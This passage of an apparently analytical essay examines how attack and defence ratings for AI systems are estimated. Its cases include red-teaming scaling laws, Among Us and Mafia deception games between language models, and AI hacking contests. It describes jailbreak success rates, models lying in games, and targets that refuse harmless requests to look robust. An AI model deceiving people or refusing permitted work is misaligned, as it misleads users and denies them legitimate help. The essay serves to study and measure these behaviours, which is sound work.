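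*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) helps to test this explanation. It had ten models question each other over 3,600 rounds. The opponent saw a question only if three outside models all accepted it. The setter lost a point for each rejected question and earned up to a point for each accepted question that the opponent got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was asked, but it came last as a setter because the outside models rejected 30% of the questions it set. Some were rejected because the working contradicted the submitted answer. In other cases, Claude had noticed a flaw while checking but corrected only its reasoning, not the question.

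Both studies that penalise setters for invalid problems also publish enough data to rank setters only by how often opponents failed their valid problems. The table below gives the rank correlation between setting score and solving ability under each scoring method.

| Study | Models | Difficulty of valid problems only | Invalid problems also count against the setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MathDuels* | 19 | 0.59 | – |
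| *The Token Games* | 18 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| *LivingArena* | 10 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Leaving out the punishment lowers the correlation in both studies, and the three figures for difficulty alone are fairly close. The exact values mean little with so few models, but the drop in both studies fits the explanation.

Under the rule in the puzzle duels, a model can still set a problem that it can't solve, by starting from the answer and hiding it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is very hard. GPT-5.4 used this idea in a six-line puzzle whose answer was the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, and Grok 4.20 failed to solve it.

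*ZeroSumEval* (2025), an earlier framework for contests between models, prevents this for mathematics questions. Its program picks a whole number up to 1,000 and asks the setter to write a question with that answer. The setter must then answer its own question in a context that does not contain the number before the opponent sees it. Success at setting therefore depends on the ability to solve. If the puzzle duels used a similar test and counted only the puzzles that the proposer could solve again without its notes, GPT-5.4 would keep 332 of its 431 wins and GPT-5.5 would keep 254 of its 273. GPT-5.4 would still be the best proposer, but by a smaller margin.

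The correlation between the two roles also depends on which models a study includes. Models that are weak in both roles make it look stronger. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder were the two weakest in both roles in *The Token Games*, and without them the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.73. In *MathDuels*, leaving out the two most lopsided models raised it by 0.20. Including or excluding a few models could therefore close the gap between the studies, or reverse it.

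Noise also lowers a correlation, and the setters' ratings are noisier in the mathematics study, which has 30 problems per author, than in the puzzle study, which has 714 puzzles per proposer. If the difficulties of one author's problems have a standard deviation of 350 points (about 2 on the logit scale), the average of 30 has a standard error of 64 points. Nine of the 19 author ratings lie between 1091 and 1226, so the order of those nine is largely due to chance. The true correlation between the roles in mathematics is probably higher than the measured 0.59.

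A model's skill at setting problems may also depend on the subject. Grok-4.20 ranked last of the 19 models that wrote mathematics problems but seventh of the 18 that wrote code puzzles. Either it is better at writing code puzzles than mathematics problems, or it did badly with the three-step procedure used to write the mathematics problems.

It is hard to say that setting and solving are more closely related in puzzles than in mathematics, because the 95% interval for the puzzle study's correlation, roughly 0.55 to 0.93, overlaps the mathematics interval of 0.55 to 0.8. It is safer to say that better solvers tend to be better setters, with large exceptions in both directions. An analyst with few results could therefore reasonably use a joint prior with a moderate correlation between attack and defence, if it is loose enough to allow for a model like Grok-4.20.

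### Stronger models

Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5.5, one of the two best solvers in the puzzle duels, scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a ranking of AI agents at legal work, includes even newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon.

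Adding stronger models would make solving strength harder to measure. GPT-5.4 failed only 5 of the 455 valid puzzles it met. If a stronger model met 455 valid puzzles and solved them all, the results would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 0.7%, and the estimate of its solving strength would depend on the prior or the penalty. Its strength as a setter would be easier to estimate, because even the best setter in the current tournament won only 60% of its rounds.

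## Can one number per side predict attack success between AI systems?

The problem-setting contests gave each model two ratings, and both took hundreds of attempts to estimate. It would take much less work to predict how often one model will succeed in attacking another from an existing score, such as a benchmark result. Panfilov and colleagues tried this for red-teaming, using each model's score on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning) both when it attacked and when it was the target. The resulting line describes the trend for most targets but fits four of them very poorly.

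### A line in the capability gap

Each attacker-target pair had 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best result over several attacks with up to 25 tries, so these are best-of-N rates and hold only for that budget. The prediction takes two steps:

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = w × gap + b

An attacker that scores 80% on the test has a gap of about +1 over a target that scores 60%. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate slope w and intercept b for each target, and their median line has a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79. On that line, each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6.

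An appendix gives the line in the form above, as a slope times the gap plus an intercept. This gives success rates of 72%, 31% and 7% at gaps of +1, 0 and −1. But the sign of the intercept is doubtful. The same appendix lists a separate line for each target, and the 23 targets that follow the trend have a median intercept of about +1.2, which would give very different predictions.

| Gap | Intercept −0.79, as printed | Intercept +1.2, the median of the 23 targets |
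|---|---|---|
| +1 | 72% | 95% |
| 0 | 31% | 77% |
| −1 | 7% | 37% |

The list of lines comes from the first version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), which used only two attacks. That does not explain the difference, since taking the best result over more attacks can only raise a success rate. The printed −0.79 may be the gap at which half the requests succeed. The intercept would then be 1.73 × 0.79 = 1.37, close to the median in the list. A positive intercept also fits better with the study's abstract, which reports that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. With an intercept of +1.2, the curve is steepest at a gap of −0.69. With the printed intercept, it is steepest at +0.46, where the attacker is still ahead. Anyone who wants to predict actual success rates should refit the line to the results for the individual pairs. The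 slope is not affected.

The slope supports one of the study's main conclusions, that attackers of fixed ability, such as human red-teamers, may become ineffective against future models. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time against a target that scores 60%. Against a target that scores 90%, the gap is 1.79 lower, so the predicted success rate falls to about 4%. This extrapolation assumes that capability itself makes targets harder to break. Newer models usually score higher and have also had more safety training, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing models. A very capable model with little safety training could be much easier to break than the line predicts.

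The line needs only a benchmark score, so it can make a prediction for a target that nobody has attacked. Panfilov and colleagues also applied their fit to held-out targets. Predicting these is harder than describing the targets in the fit, because a new target has no fitted intercept and the prediction has to use the typical one. If targets' intercepts had a standard deviation of 1 around the line and the prediction for a new target was 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

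### The four Llama models

Four early models from Meta's open Llama family were far more robust than the line predicted. For example, if the line predicts a 50% success rate against a target that scores 60%, but the attacker succeeds on only 2 of 50 requests, the observed logit is −3.2 instead of 0. Capability alone would explain that result only if the target scored about 90%.

The usual remedy is to give each target a free defence parameter. In the earlier notation, the capability line sets every attack strength to w × (the attacker's capability) and every defence strength to w × (the target's capability). A free parameter lets a target's defence be stronger or weaker than its benchmark score implies. The separate intercepts already allow this in part, because with a common slope a target whose intercept is 3 lower has a defence strength 3 higher. Each attacker's strength, however, still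 depends only on its benchmark score.

Leaving out the four models may be reasonable when fitting the general trend, but it discards the best evidence about what safety training can achieve. The fit can also depend on how the analyst handles cells with no successes, which are common for robust targets. Replacing 0 out of 50 with half a success gives a logit of −4.6, and replacing it with a tenth of a success gives −6.2, so a line fitted to observed logits depends on an arbitrary choice. A logistic regression on the counts doesn't require this choice.

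### Why a shared score cannot separate the roles

Under the capability line, a system that is one unit better than another in attack is also one unit better in defence. Because the formula assumes this, no result can show that a system attacks better than it defends.

The assumption can be tested on pairs that attacked each other. If A attacks B, the gap has one sign, and if B attacks A it has the other, so the two cancel when we add the logits. The sum is 2b for every pair, and in terms of odds,

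odds(A on B) × odds(B on A) = e^(2b)

The three systems X, Y and Z from the first section fail this test. X and Z each succeed in 80% of their attacks on the other, so the odds are 4 in each direction and their product is 16. The product is 1 for X and Y, and 1/16 for Y and Z. If the log-odds of success were a linear function of the difference between two systems' scores, all three products would be equal. Giving each system separate attack and defence strengths removes this restriction.

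With 50 attempts in each direction and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval for such a product runs from about 0.46 to 2.2 times the estimate. That is precise enough to detect differences like those between X, Y and Z. The test cannot include the closed commercial models that Panfilov and colleagues used only as targets, because those models have no results as attackers.

A less drastic change is to keep the benchmark score but give it two slopes:

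logit(success rate) = μ + β × (attacker's capability) − γ × (target's capability)

If β is larger than γ, capability helps more in attack than in defence. The analyst can then add each system's own deviation to both terms and shrink it towards zero, as with the priors from outside scores described earlier. Attack and defence may also need different scores. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, so a measure of social skill might predict attack strength better than a general score, but there is no obvious reason it should also predict how well a model resists.

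### Defence by refusal

A free defence parameter is also higher for a target that refuses too much. A target that refuses every request has infinite defence strength but is useless. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 refuses some harmless requests, so part of its robustness may come from refusing too readily.

Researchers therefore have to score harmless requests too. One way to model the trade-off is to assume that the target refuses any request that looks more suspicious than a threshold its developers choose. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time and the target refuses 5% of harmless requests. If lowering the threshold raises both refusal rates by 1 on the logit scale, attacks succeed 14% of the time and the target refuses 12.5% of harmless requests. The defence strength rises by 1, although the target is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

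The gap between the two refusal rates measures that ability directly:

separation = logit(share of harmful requests refused) − logit(share of harmless requests refused)

A target that refuses 96% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones has a separation of 6.7. One that refuses 96% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones has a separation of 4.0. An ordinary red-teaming table would give both the same defence strength. In this simple model, moving a target's refusal threshold doesn't change its separation. The results should still include both refusal rates, because a hospital and a children's homework site may want different thresholds.

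The harmless requests have to look somewhat like harmful ones, or even an overcautious target will answer nearly all of them. Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 12.5% with 80% probability takes about 220 harmless requests for each model, more than four times the number of harmful requests in each pair here.

The same problem appears in security contests, where a defender can block attacks on a program by breaking the program. This is a good reason to set operational requirements for patches, as Balassone and colleagues did.

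### Testing whether the strengths combine

A model that gives each system separate attack and defence strengths still assumes that the attacker's and defender's strengths combine without interaction. An interaction is a pair's departure from what these strengths predict, for example because the attacker is good at finding the one kind of flaw that the defender leaves open.

The fitting loop's worked example passed the test of this assumption for three systems:

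rate(A on B) × rate(B on C) × rate(C on A) = rate(A on C) × rate(C on B) × rate(B on A)

Both products were 48 there, but a calculation shows how little that proves. The logarithm of the ratio between the two products has a variance of about the sum of 1/count over the six cells:

1/8 + 1/6 + 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/12 = 2.4

The standard error is therefore 1.5, and the 95% interval for the true ratio is about 1/20 to 20, so a fairly strong interaction could easily have produced the same table.

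The next example has the pattern of rock–paper–scissors. A breaks into B's machines easily, B into C's, and C into A's.

| Attacker | against A | against B | against C | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | – | 10 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 2 | – | 12 |
| Conceded | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The products are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, a ratio of 125. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 9 to 1,700, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Every system has the same totals, so the fitting loop gives all three the same attack number and the same vulnerability. It therefore predicts 6 successes in all six cells, where the actual counts are 10 or 2.

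When the data are successes out of a number of attempts, the same test applies with odds in place of rates. The capability line always satisfies it, because the gaps around a circle add up to zero in both directions. A clear failure of the test is therefore evidence against both the shared score and the separate strengths. If the product of the odds in a pair's two directions differs between pairs, that is evidence against only the shared score.

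The circular test needs systems that play both roles. When attackers and targets are different systems, the analyst can use two of each. For attackers P and Q and targets R and S, the requirement is

odds(P on R) × odds(Q on S) = odds(P on S) × odds(Q on R)

In other words, P's lead over Q must be the same against every target. This rule fails if the separate slopes in the red-teaming study truly differ. If P is one unit more capable than Q, its odds of success are 2.7 times Q's against a target with a slope of 1, and 12 times Q's against a target with a slope of 2.5. A target's slope has the same effect as a task's discrimination in a benchmark.

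A full table of 22 attackers and 29 targets has 638 cells and is used to estimate 50 strengths, which leaves 588 independent checks of this kind. About 29 would fail at the 5% level by chance alone, so picking out the most striking failures proves little. A better test is the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that matches every cell exactly and the model under test. If the strengths combine without interaction and each cell has enough successes and failures, the deviance should be near 588, give or take about 70. A much larger value would be evidence of interaction.

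### Circles among real AI systems

Trained game-playing programs have produced patterns like rock–paper–scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in contests with one winner, Elo ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. This is the same as the circular test, because in such a contest each player's odds of winning are the inverse of its opponent's.

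Their example uses three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Predicted by Elo | Predicted with an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
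| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Across all eight rated programs, adding the interaction term cut the distance between predicted and actual win rates from 0.85 to 0.35. Balduzzi and colleagues measured that distance on the same table they used to fit the ratings, so a model with more numbers was likely to come closer. The wrong favourites are more convincing evidence of a circle, because no set of single ratings could get all three favourites right.

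*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports another possible circle among teams of simulated footballers, after a tournament of a million matches between ten trained teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, and B won or drew 71.1% of its games against team C. But B won the other 40.3% of its games against A, so if more than 19.4% of those games were draws, B beat A more often than A beat B.

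Both examples involve programs trained to play one game, so they do not show how common circles are among general language models attacking one another.

### Adding an interaction term

An interaction model adds a term to the usual formula:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + aᵢ − dⱼ + xᵢⱼ

If each xᵢⱼ could take any value independently, the model would match every filled cell and predict nothing about the empty ones. Researchers therefore calculate xᵢⱼ from a few numbers per system, which they can picture as the system's position on a map.

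The blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims (2016) gives each player two points. The blade is where the player strikes and the chest is where it is vulnerable. A player gains an advantage if its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) writes one version as

logit P(i beats j) = |bladeⱼ − chestᵢ|² − |bladeᵢ − chestⱼ|² + γᵢ − γⱼ

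where the γ's are ordinary ratings. Two dimensions are enough for rock–paper–scissors, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains. Put the three chests at the corners of a triangle, then place rock's blade on scissors' chest, scissors' blade on paper's chest and paper's blade on rock's chest. If the sides of the triangle have length 2 and the ratings are equal, rock beats scissors with a logit of 4 − 0 = 4, or 98% of the time.

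Blade and chest vectors naturally extend attack and defence strengths, and have a direction as well as a size. In a table with separate attacker and defender roles, the simplest version adds the dot product of the attacker's blade and the defender's chest to aᵢ − dⱼ.

Balduzzi and colleagues use a more compact form, which they call multidimensional Elo. In its smallest version, each player has a rating r and two further coordinates, c and c′:

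logit P(i beats j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + cᵢc′ⱼ − c′ᵢcⱼ

Swapping i and j reverses the expression's sign, so the two win probabilities always add up to 1. If we draw each player's coordinates as an arrow, the last two terms are largest when the arrows are at right angles and zero when they point the same way. Three equally long arrows 120 degrees apart produce a cycle in which each player beats the next. This formula suits a game like Go, but in red-teaming, A's chance of success against B and B's against A don't have to add up to 1.

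*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (November 2026) places language models and benchmark questions on the same map. It adds one term to the Rasch model:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = θᵢ + βⱼ − distance(i, j)

θᵢ is the model's overall performance and βⱼ is how easy the question is. A model does better on questions near it on the map. Two models based on Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy was better at questions about adjective order and Smaug was better at a kind of logical deduction. A Rasch model would give them almost the same chance on every question.

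Much of the pattern on the map arose because questions with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", were often close together. One set of 250 navigation questions split into two clusters, 145 with the answer "No" and 105 with the answer "Yes". When the researchers adjusted the scores for each model's estimated tendency to do better on particular answers, two models whose totals differed by 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

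An interaction in a red-teaming table needs the same scrutiny, because automatic judges' errors also vary from pair to pair. An analyst should reread the conversations behind the largest interactions before concluding that one model is especially vulnerable to another.

### The cost in data

Fitting interaction terms takes many results. The table below shows how many numbers a fit must estimate when each attacker and each defender has a position in one or two dimensions and the analyst multiplies the positions, as in the simple blade-chest version above.

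| Design | Cells | Strengths only | With a one-dimensional interaction | With a two-dimensional interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 systems, all pairs | 12 | 7 | 12 | – |
| 8 systems, all pairs | 56 | 15 | 28 | 39 |
| 18 systems, all pairs | 306 | 35 | 68 | 99 |
| 22 attackers and 29 targets | 638 | 50 | 98 | 144 |

With four systems, even one dimension uses as many numbers as there are cells, so no results are left to test the fit. With three systems, one result is left after fitting the strengths, which is enough to detect a circle but not to place the systems on a map. The blade-chest model has the same problem. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* gives its number of parameters, after removing redundant ones, as 2d(n − 1) for n players in d dimensions. Three players in two dimensions therefore need 8 parameters, but they have only three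 win probabilities, one for each pair.

The number of attempts in each cell matters as much as the number of cells. In an even contest, the observed logit of a cell has a standard error of about 0.28 with 50 attempts, 0.45 with 20 and 1.15 with three. An interaction of 0.5 is therefore hard to detect in any single cell, and in a tournament with three contests per pair the standard error is more than twice the size of the interaction. By comparison, the November 2026 study fitted about 21,000 numbers to nearly 7.8 million answers.

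*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* notes that very little is known about the right number of dimensions for blade-chest models, and a small table has few held-out results to choose it by. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) does not assume that the players have a single underlying order. Models of this kind can cope with many missing pairs if the table of win probabilities has a simple enough structure, but the theory behind them is for large numbers of players, so it offers little reassurance about a table of eight AI systems.

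For small tables, a simpler option is to treat each xᵢⱼ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a common spread, which adds only one parameter. The spread measures how far pairs typically depart from what their strengths predict, and including it widens the intervals for untested pairs. It doesn't explain why a particular attacker does well against a particular target. If the spread is 0.5 and the strengths predict a 50% success rate, the true rate for an untested pair could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, even if we knew both systems' strengths exactly.

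## Do role ratings from deception games and hacking contests measure offence and defence?

Attack and defence strengths describe who wins in each role, but not how. An impostor in a deception game can win without fooling anyone, and a computer can stay safe because the attacker ran out of time. Studies of the game Among Us and of hacking contests name their results after skills such as deception, detection and defence, and they publish enough data to check whether the results measure those skills.

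### Deception and detection ratings in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play 2,054 text-based games of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors drawn at random from the models. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship, while impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step limit.

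Each model has a deception rating from its games as an impostor and a detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Both start at 1500 and are updated after each game by Elo's rule with K = 32, using the other side's average rating as the opponent's rating. Suppose two impostors rated 1600 and 1400 beat a crew that averages 1500. The stronger impostor had an expected score of 0.64 and gains 11.5 points, while the weaker one had 0.36 and gains 20.5. The rule ignores an impostor's partner, so the weaker player gains more even if the stronger one was responsible for the win.

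The models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, had much higher deception ratings than the others but similar detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that AI progress is improving deception more than detection.

### What "better at deceiving than detecting" means

The two ratings have separate, arbitrary zeros, so a model with a deception rating of 1600 and a detection rating of 1500 is not necessarily better at deceiving than at detecting. Even the deception ratings run from about 1500 to 1900 in one of the paper's charts and from about 1350 to 1650 in another. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compare the two ratings by drawing a line with a slope of 1 through the average of both. A model above the line has a deception rating that is further above average than its detection rating, but the average covers only these 18 models.

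The line also assumes that a rating point represents the same difference in skill on both scales, which is doubtful because players work in teams. Suppose a team plays at the average strength of its members, which is how the rule treats the opposing side. An impostor who is 1 logit stronger than average raises the average of a team of two by 0.5, while a crewmate who is 1 logit stronger raises the average of a team of five by only 0.2. One logit is 174 Elo points, so the impostor's rating would settle about 87 points above average and the crewmate's about 35. A model that is 1 logit stronger than average in both roles would therefore lie about 52 points above the line, and one that is 1 logit weaker in both would lie about 52 points below it. If reasoning models are better players in both roles, this effect alone would make them look like specialists in deception.

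The published ratings fit this pattern, since deception ratings span about 300 points and detection ratings only about 150. But shared credit probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If seats were drawn evenly, each model had about 570 crewmate seats, which gives its detection rating a standard error of about 15 points. If the reasoning models were much better detectors as a group, some of that lead should still have appeared in the ratings.

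A smaller experiment of 400 further games avoids the problem by having one model play all the crewmates in a game and one play all the impostors. Llama 3.3, the larger model, did better as the impostors, and Phi 4 did better as the crewmates. Sharing credit can shrink a lead but can't reverse it, so this result is better evidence that the roles need different abilities, although it covers only one pair of models.

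For mixed teams, the remedy is to put every player into the formula:

logit P(impostors win) = μ + (a of both impostors, added) − (d of all five crewmates, added)

Whitaker and colleagues estimated the abilities of individual footballers in a similar way. To compare roles fairly, the analyst should then compare whole teams made up of a single model, which have strengths of 2a and 5d. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have released summaries of all 2,054 games, so anyone could redo the fit this way.

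### Checking the ratings against players' beliefs

Even a perfect fit would not show that impostors win by deceiving. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this directly with a version of the game called AmongUs-X, which covers 21 models and 8,718 games. Before and after the discussion in each meeting, every living player gives the probability that each of the others is an impostor. Two of the study's eight measures match the names of the roles' main skills:

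- **Detection skill** is 1 minus the average squared difference between a player's stated probabilities and the truth (1 for an impostor, 0 for a crewmate).
- **Deceptive efficacy** is the crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor before the discussion minus their suspicion after it. If suspicion falls from 40% to 30%, the impostor scores +0.10.

A third measure, objective viability, combines the share of the crew that an impostor kills with the share of the game that it survives.

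The main comparison uses 6,798 games in which one model played the whole crew and a different model played every impostor, so models never shared credit for a result. Mirakhor rated each model in each role by the logit of its win rate, then repeated the analysis with a Bradley–Terry model and with the TrueSkill rating system. The table shows how strongly the ratings of 20 models correlate with the measured skills.

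| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection skill | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and kills with survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Crewmates' ratings track how well they detect impostors, but under every method, impostors' ratings hardly track how well they deceive. Crewmate ratings also correlated at 0.83 with how much a crew agreed on whom to eject, so they reflect both spotting the impostor and voting together.

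The study's intervals are too narrow for comparing models because they come from resampling games and meetings but not the 20 models. Treating the models as a sample gives 95% intervals of about 0.57 to 0.92 for detection, −0.25 to 0.60 for deception and 0.03 to 0.76 for kills with survival. Detection is therefore clearly linked to win rate, but the data don't establish that survival matters more than deception. Bradley–Terry ratings adjust for the strength of opponents, which matters because the schedule included only 74 of the 380 possible pairings. With these ratings, the interval for detection reaches down to zero.

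The simulator's design also makes the study's conclusion about deception less certain. The simulator gives every impostor an alibi and a menu of three lies after a kill, and rejects statements that would give the impostor away. With these checks on, 54.6% of impostors' statements in meetings contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without them. This help probably makes the models' deception more alike, and a skill that varies little between models cannot correlate strongly with winning.

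In games where a model played both sides, every model had a negative deceptive efficacy, from −0.167 to −0.005. Mirakhor goes too far in concluding that the impostors won without successfully deceiving anyone. Discussion brings out real evidence, so suspicion of a guilty player should rise. If a confession would have raised suspicion by 60 percentage points and a lie raised it by only 2, the lie worked well, but it would score −0.02 on this measure.

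Mirakhor also argues that the stated probabilities are accurate enough to trust, because they match the observed frequencies almost perfectly in games between different models. But in the table behind this claim, only 2% to 6% of the judged players are impostors. Under the game's rules, at least one in five of the other living players must be an impostor, so the table probably includes many cases that were not real judgements. In games where one model played both sides, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average.

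Those games are also a poor guide to skill in either role, because one side's win is the other side's loss. Llama 3.2 3B won 60% of its games as the impostor, more than any other model, but its crewmates were the worst at detecting impostors. Across the 21 models, the impostor's win rate correlated at 0.65 with deceptive efficacy, although the study describes the relationship as flat. A crew that is easy to deceive raises both the win rate and deceptive efficacy, which would explain why the correlation falls to 0.22 when a different model plays the crew.

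In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that swapped roles, the crew won whichever model played it. A single rating per model plus a term for the advantage of playing the crew would predict this pattern, just as two evenly matched football teams can each win at home. The pattern therefore doesn't prove, as Mirakhor claims, that one number per model cannot describe the results. The size of the crew's advantage depends on the rules. When one model played both sides, impostors won 6.5% of games with one impostor against four crewmates, and 54.4% with two against four.

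*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that impostors in 1,100 games of Among Us mostly used evasive answers instead of outright lies. They were more evasive under pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* used a game in which three players share a secret word and the fourth has a related one. Across nine models and 90,720 games, detection accuracy correlated with results at about 0.61, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.17).

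### A game with fewer ways to win

A win rate measures a skill well only if using that skill is the main way to win. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) therefore cuts the party game Mafia down to four players: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective normally accuse each other, so the remaining villager decides the game. Only one player is left in each role, so nobody shares credit with a teammate doing the same job. The mafioso also cannot win by killing quickly or waiting for a time limit.

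The model of the results is

logit P(mafioso wins) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. A villager with v = 0 votes at random. The formula has no general level μ, because a mafioso and a detective who are equally convincing should each win half the time. A model's m and d are therefore on a common scale, and m > d means that its mafioso would usually beat its own detective when the villager's v is positive. The sensitivity v is a slope, like a task's discrimination, so the formula gives no meaning to "better at deceiving than detecting". The scale still needs anchors, and Costa and Vicente set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1.

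Each of 140 combinations of ten models played 100 games. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, close to guessing. The gap between detectives came partly from whether they spoke up. GPT-5 Mini named the mafioso in the first round in 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B did not disclose its role in 69.9% of its games.

The formula's typical error was about 8.5 percentage points on combinations left out of the fit, compared with 17.7 for always predicting 50%. Chance alone would account for up to 5 points of that error with 100 games per combination, so the formula leaves little unexplained. The test covered only combinations in which one model played at least two of the roles. Speaking order also adds some luck to the game, since detectives did 7.1 points better when they spoke last.

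Another way to separate deception from winning is to give every deceiver the same judge. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has one language model read transcripts of Mafia games and guess the two mafia members, then compares the judge's accuracy on games played by AI systems and games played by people. Lower accuracy indicates better deception. Using one judge removes the effect of different opponents, but the scores still depend on the choice of judge.

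### Hacking contests with one model on every side

Balassone and colleagues' hacking contests raise the same problem for defence. They ran 23 matches between two teams on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform, with Claude Sonnet 4 as both the attacking and the defending agent on each team. Of the 46 team entries, 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's machine and 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw on their own machine, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019).

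These numbers cannot give attack and defence strengths per system, because the study tests only one system, Claude Sonnet 4. The results table has one row and one column, so the counting rule gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 quantity, the model's success rate when attacking itself under these rules. The rest of the study compares two kinds of task, and the comparison depends on what counts as success. The table below gives the options, some of which come from counting entries in the published match results.

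| What counts as success | Entries out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence:** no break-in | 33 | 71.7% |
| **Defence:** found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| **Defence:** patched a flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| **Defence:** patched a flaw and kept the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| **Defence:** patched, kept running and no break-in | 7 | 15.2% |
| **Attack:** broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| **Attack:** captured the user's secret file | 6 | 13.0% |
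| **Attack:** captured the administrator's secret file | 1 | 2.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the roles under the two stricter definitions of defence, and describe this as near-parity. But they kept the easiest definition of attack throughout. If attackers also had to capture the user's file, their success rate would be 13.0%, close to the 15.2% for the strictest defence. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the roles are equal, because the 95% interval for patching with the service running goes from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack.

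Patching a flaw also did not reliably keep attackers out. In the match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Some break-ins on patched machines may have happened before the patch or used a different flaw. The difference is too small to show that patching does harm, but a patching rate does not measure resistance to attack.

Defenders also started with administrator access to their own machine, while attackers had only the other machine's network address. The attacking agents struggled with a common tool for controlling a remote machine and needed human guidance. A longer match or a working tool could change the balance between the roles even if the model stayed the same.

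### Is it conservative to ignore the pairing?

Each team produced one attack result and one defence result in the same match, but Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats all the results as independent. They call this conservative because they expect a paired analysis to make any difference more significant.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the teams that succeeded in exactly one role. Here 17 teams patched without breaking in and 5 broke in without patching. If the two tasks were equally easy, a split at least this uneven would happen with probability 0.017. This is only slightly lower than the original 0.019 because teams that succeeded in one role were hardly more likely to succeed in the other. Eight teams succeeded in both, compared with about seven expected by chance.

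The original test is also too optimistic because the two teams' results in a match are linked. Both defend identical machines, so both tend to patch an obvious flaw and miss an obscure one. Both teams patched in 9 matches, neither did in 7, and exactly one did in the other 7. If the teams' results were independent, exactly one would have patched in about 11 matches. To allow for this, we can subtract break-ins from patches in each match and add up the differences. If every match were equally likely to favour either role, a total at least as large as the observed one would occur with probability 0.049. Four machines appear twice in the match results, and treating each machine as the unit raises this probability to 0.13.

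The claim that the test was conservative is therefore true by a small margin if we consider only the pairing within teams, but false once we account for the shared machines. The evidence that patching was easier than breaking in is much weaker than the published p-value implies.

Some of the researchers, including the first two named on the paper, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt that software, so these researchers have an interest in finding that AI defends well. To the researchers' credit, they published every match, which let outsiders run the checks above.

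### From roles to systems

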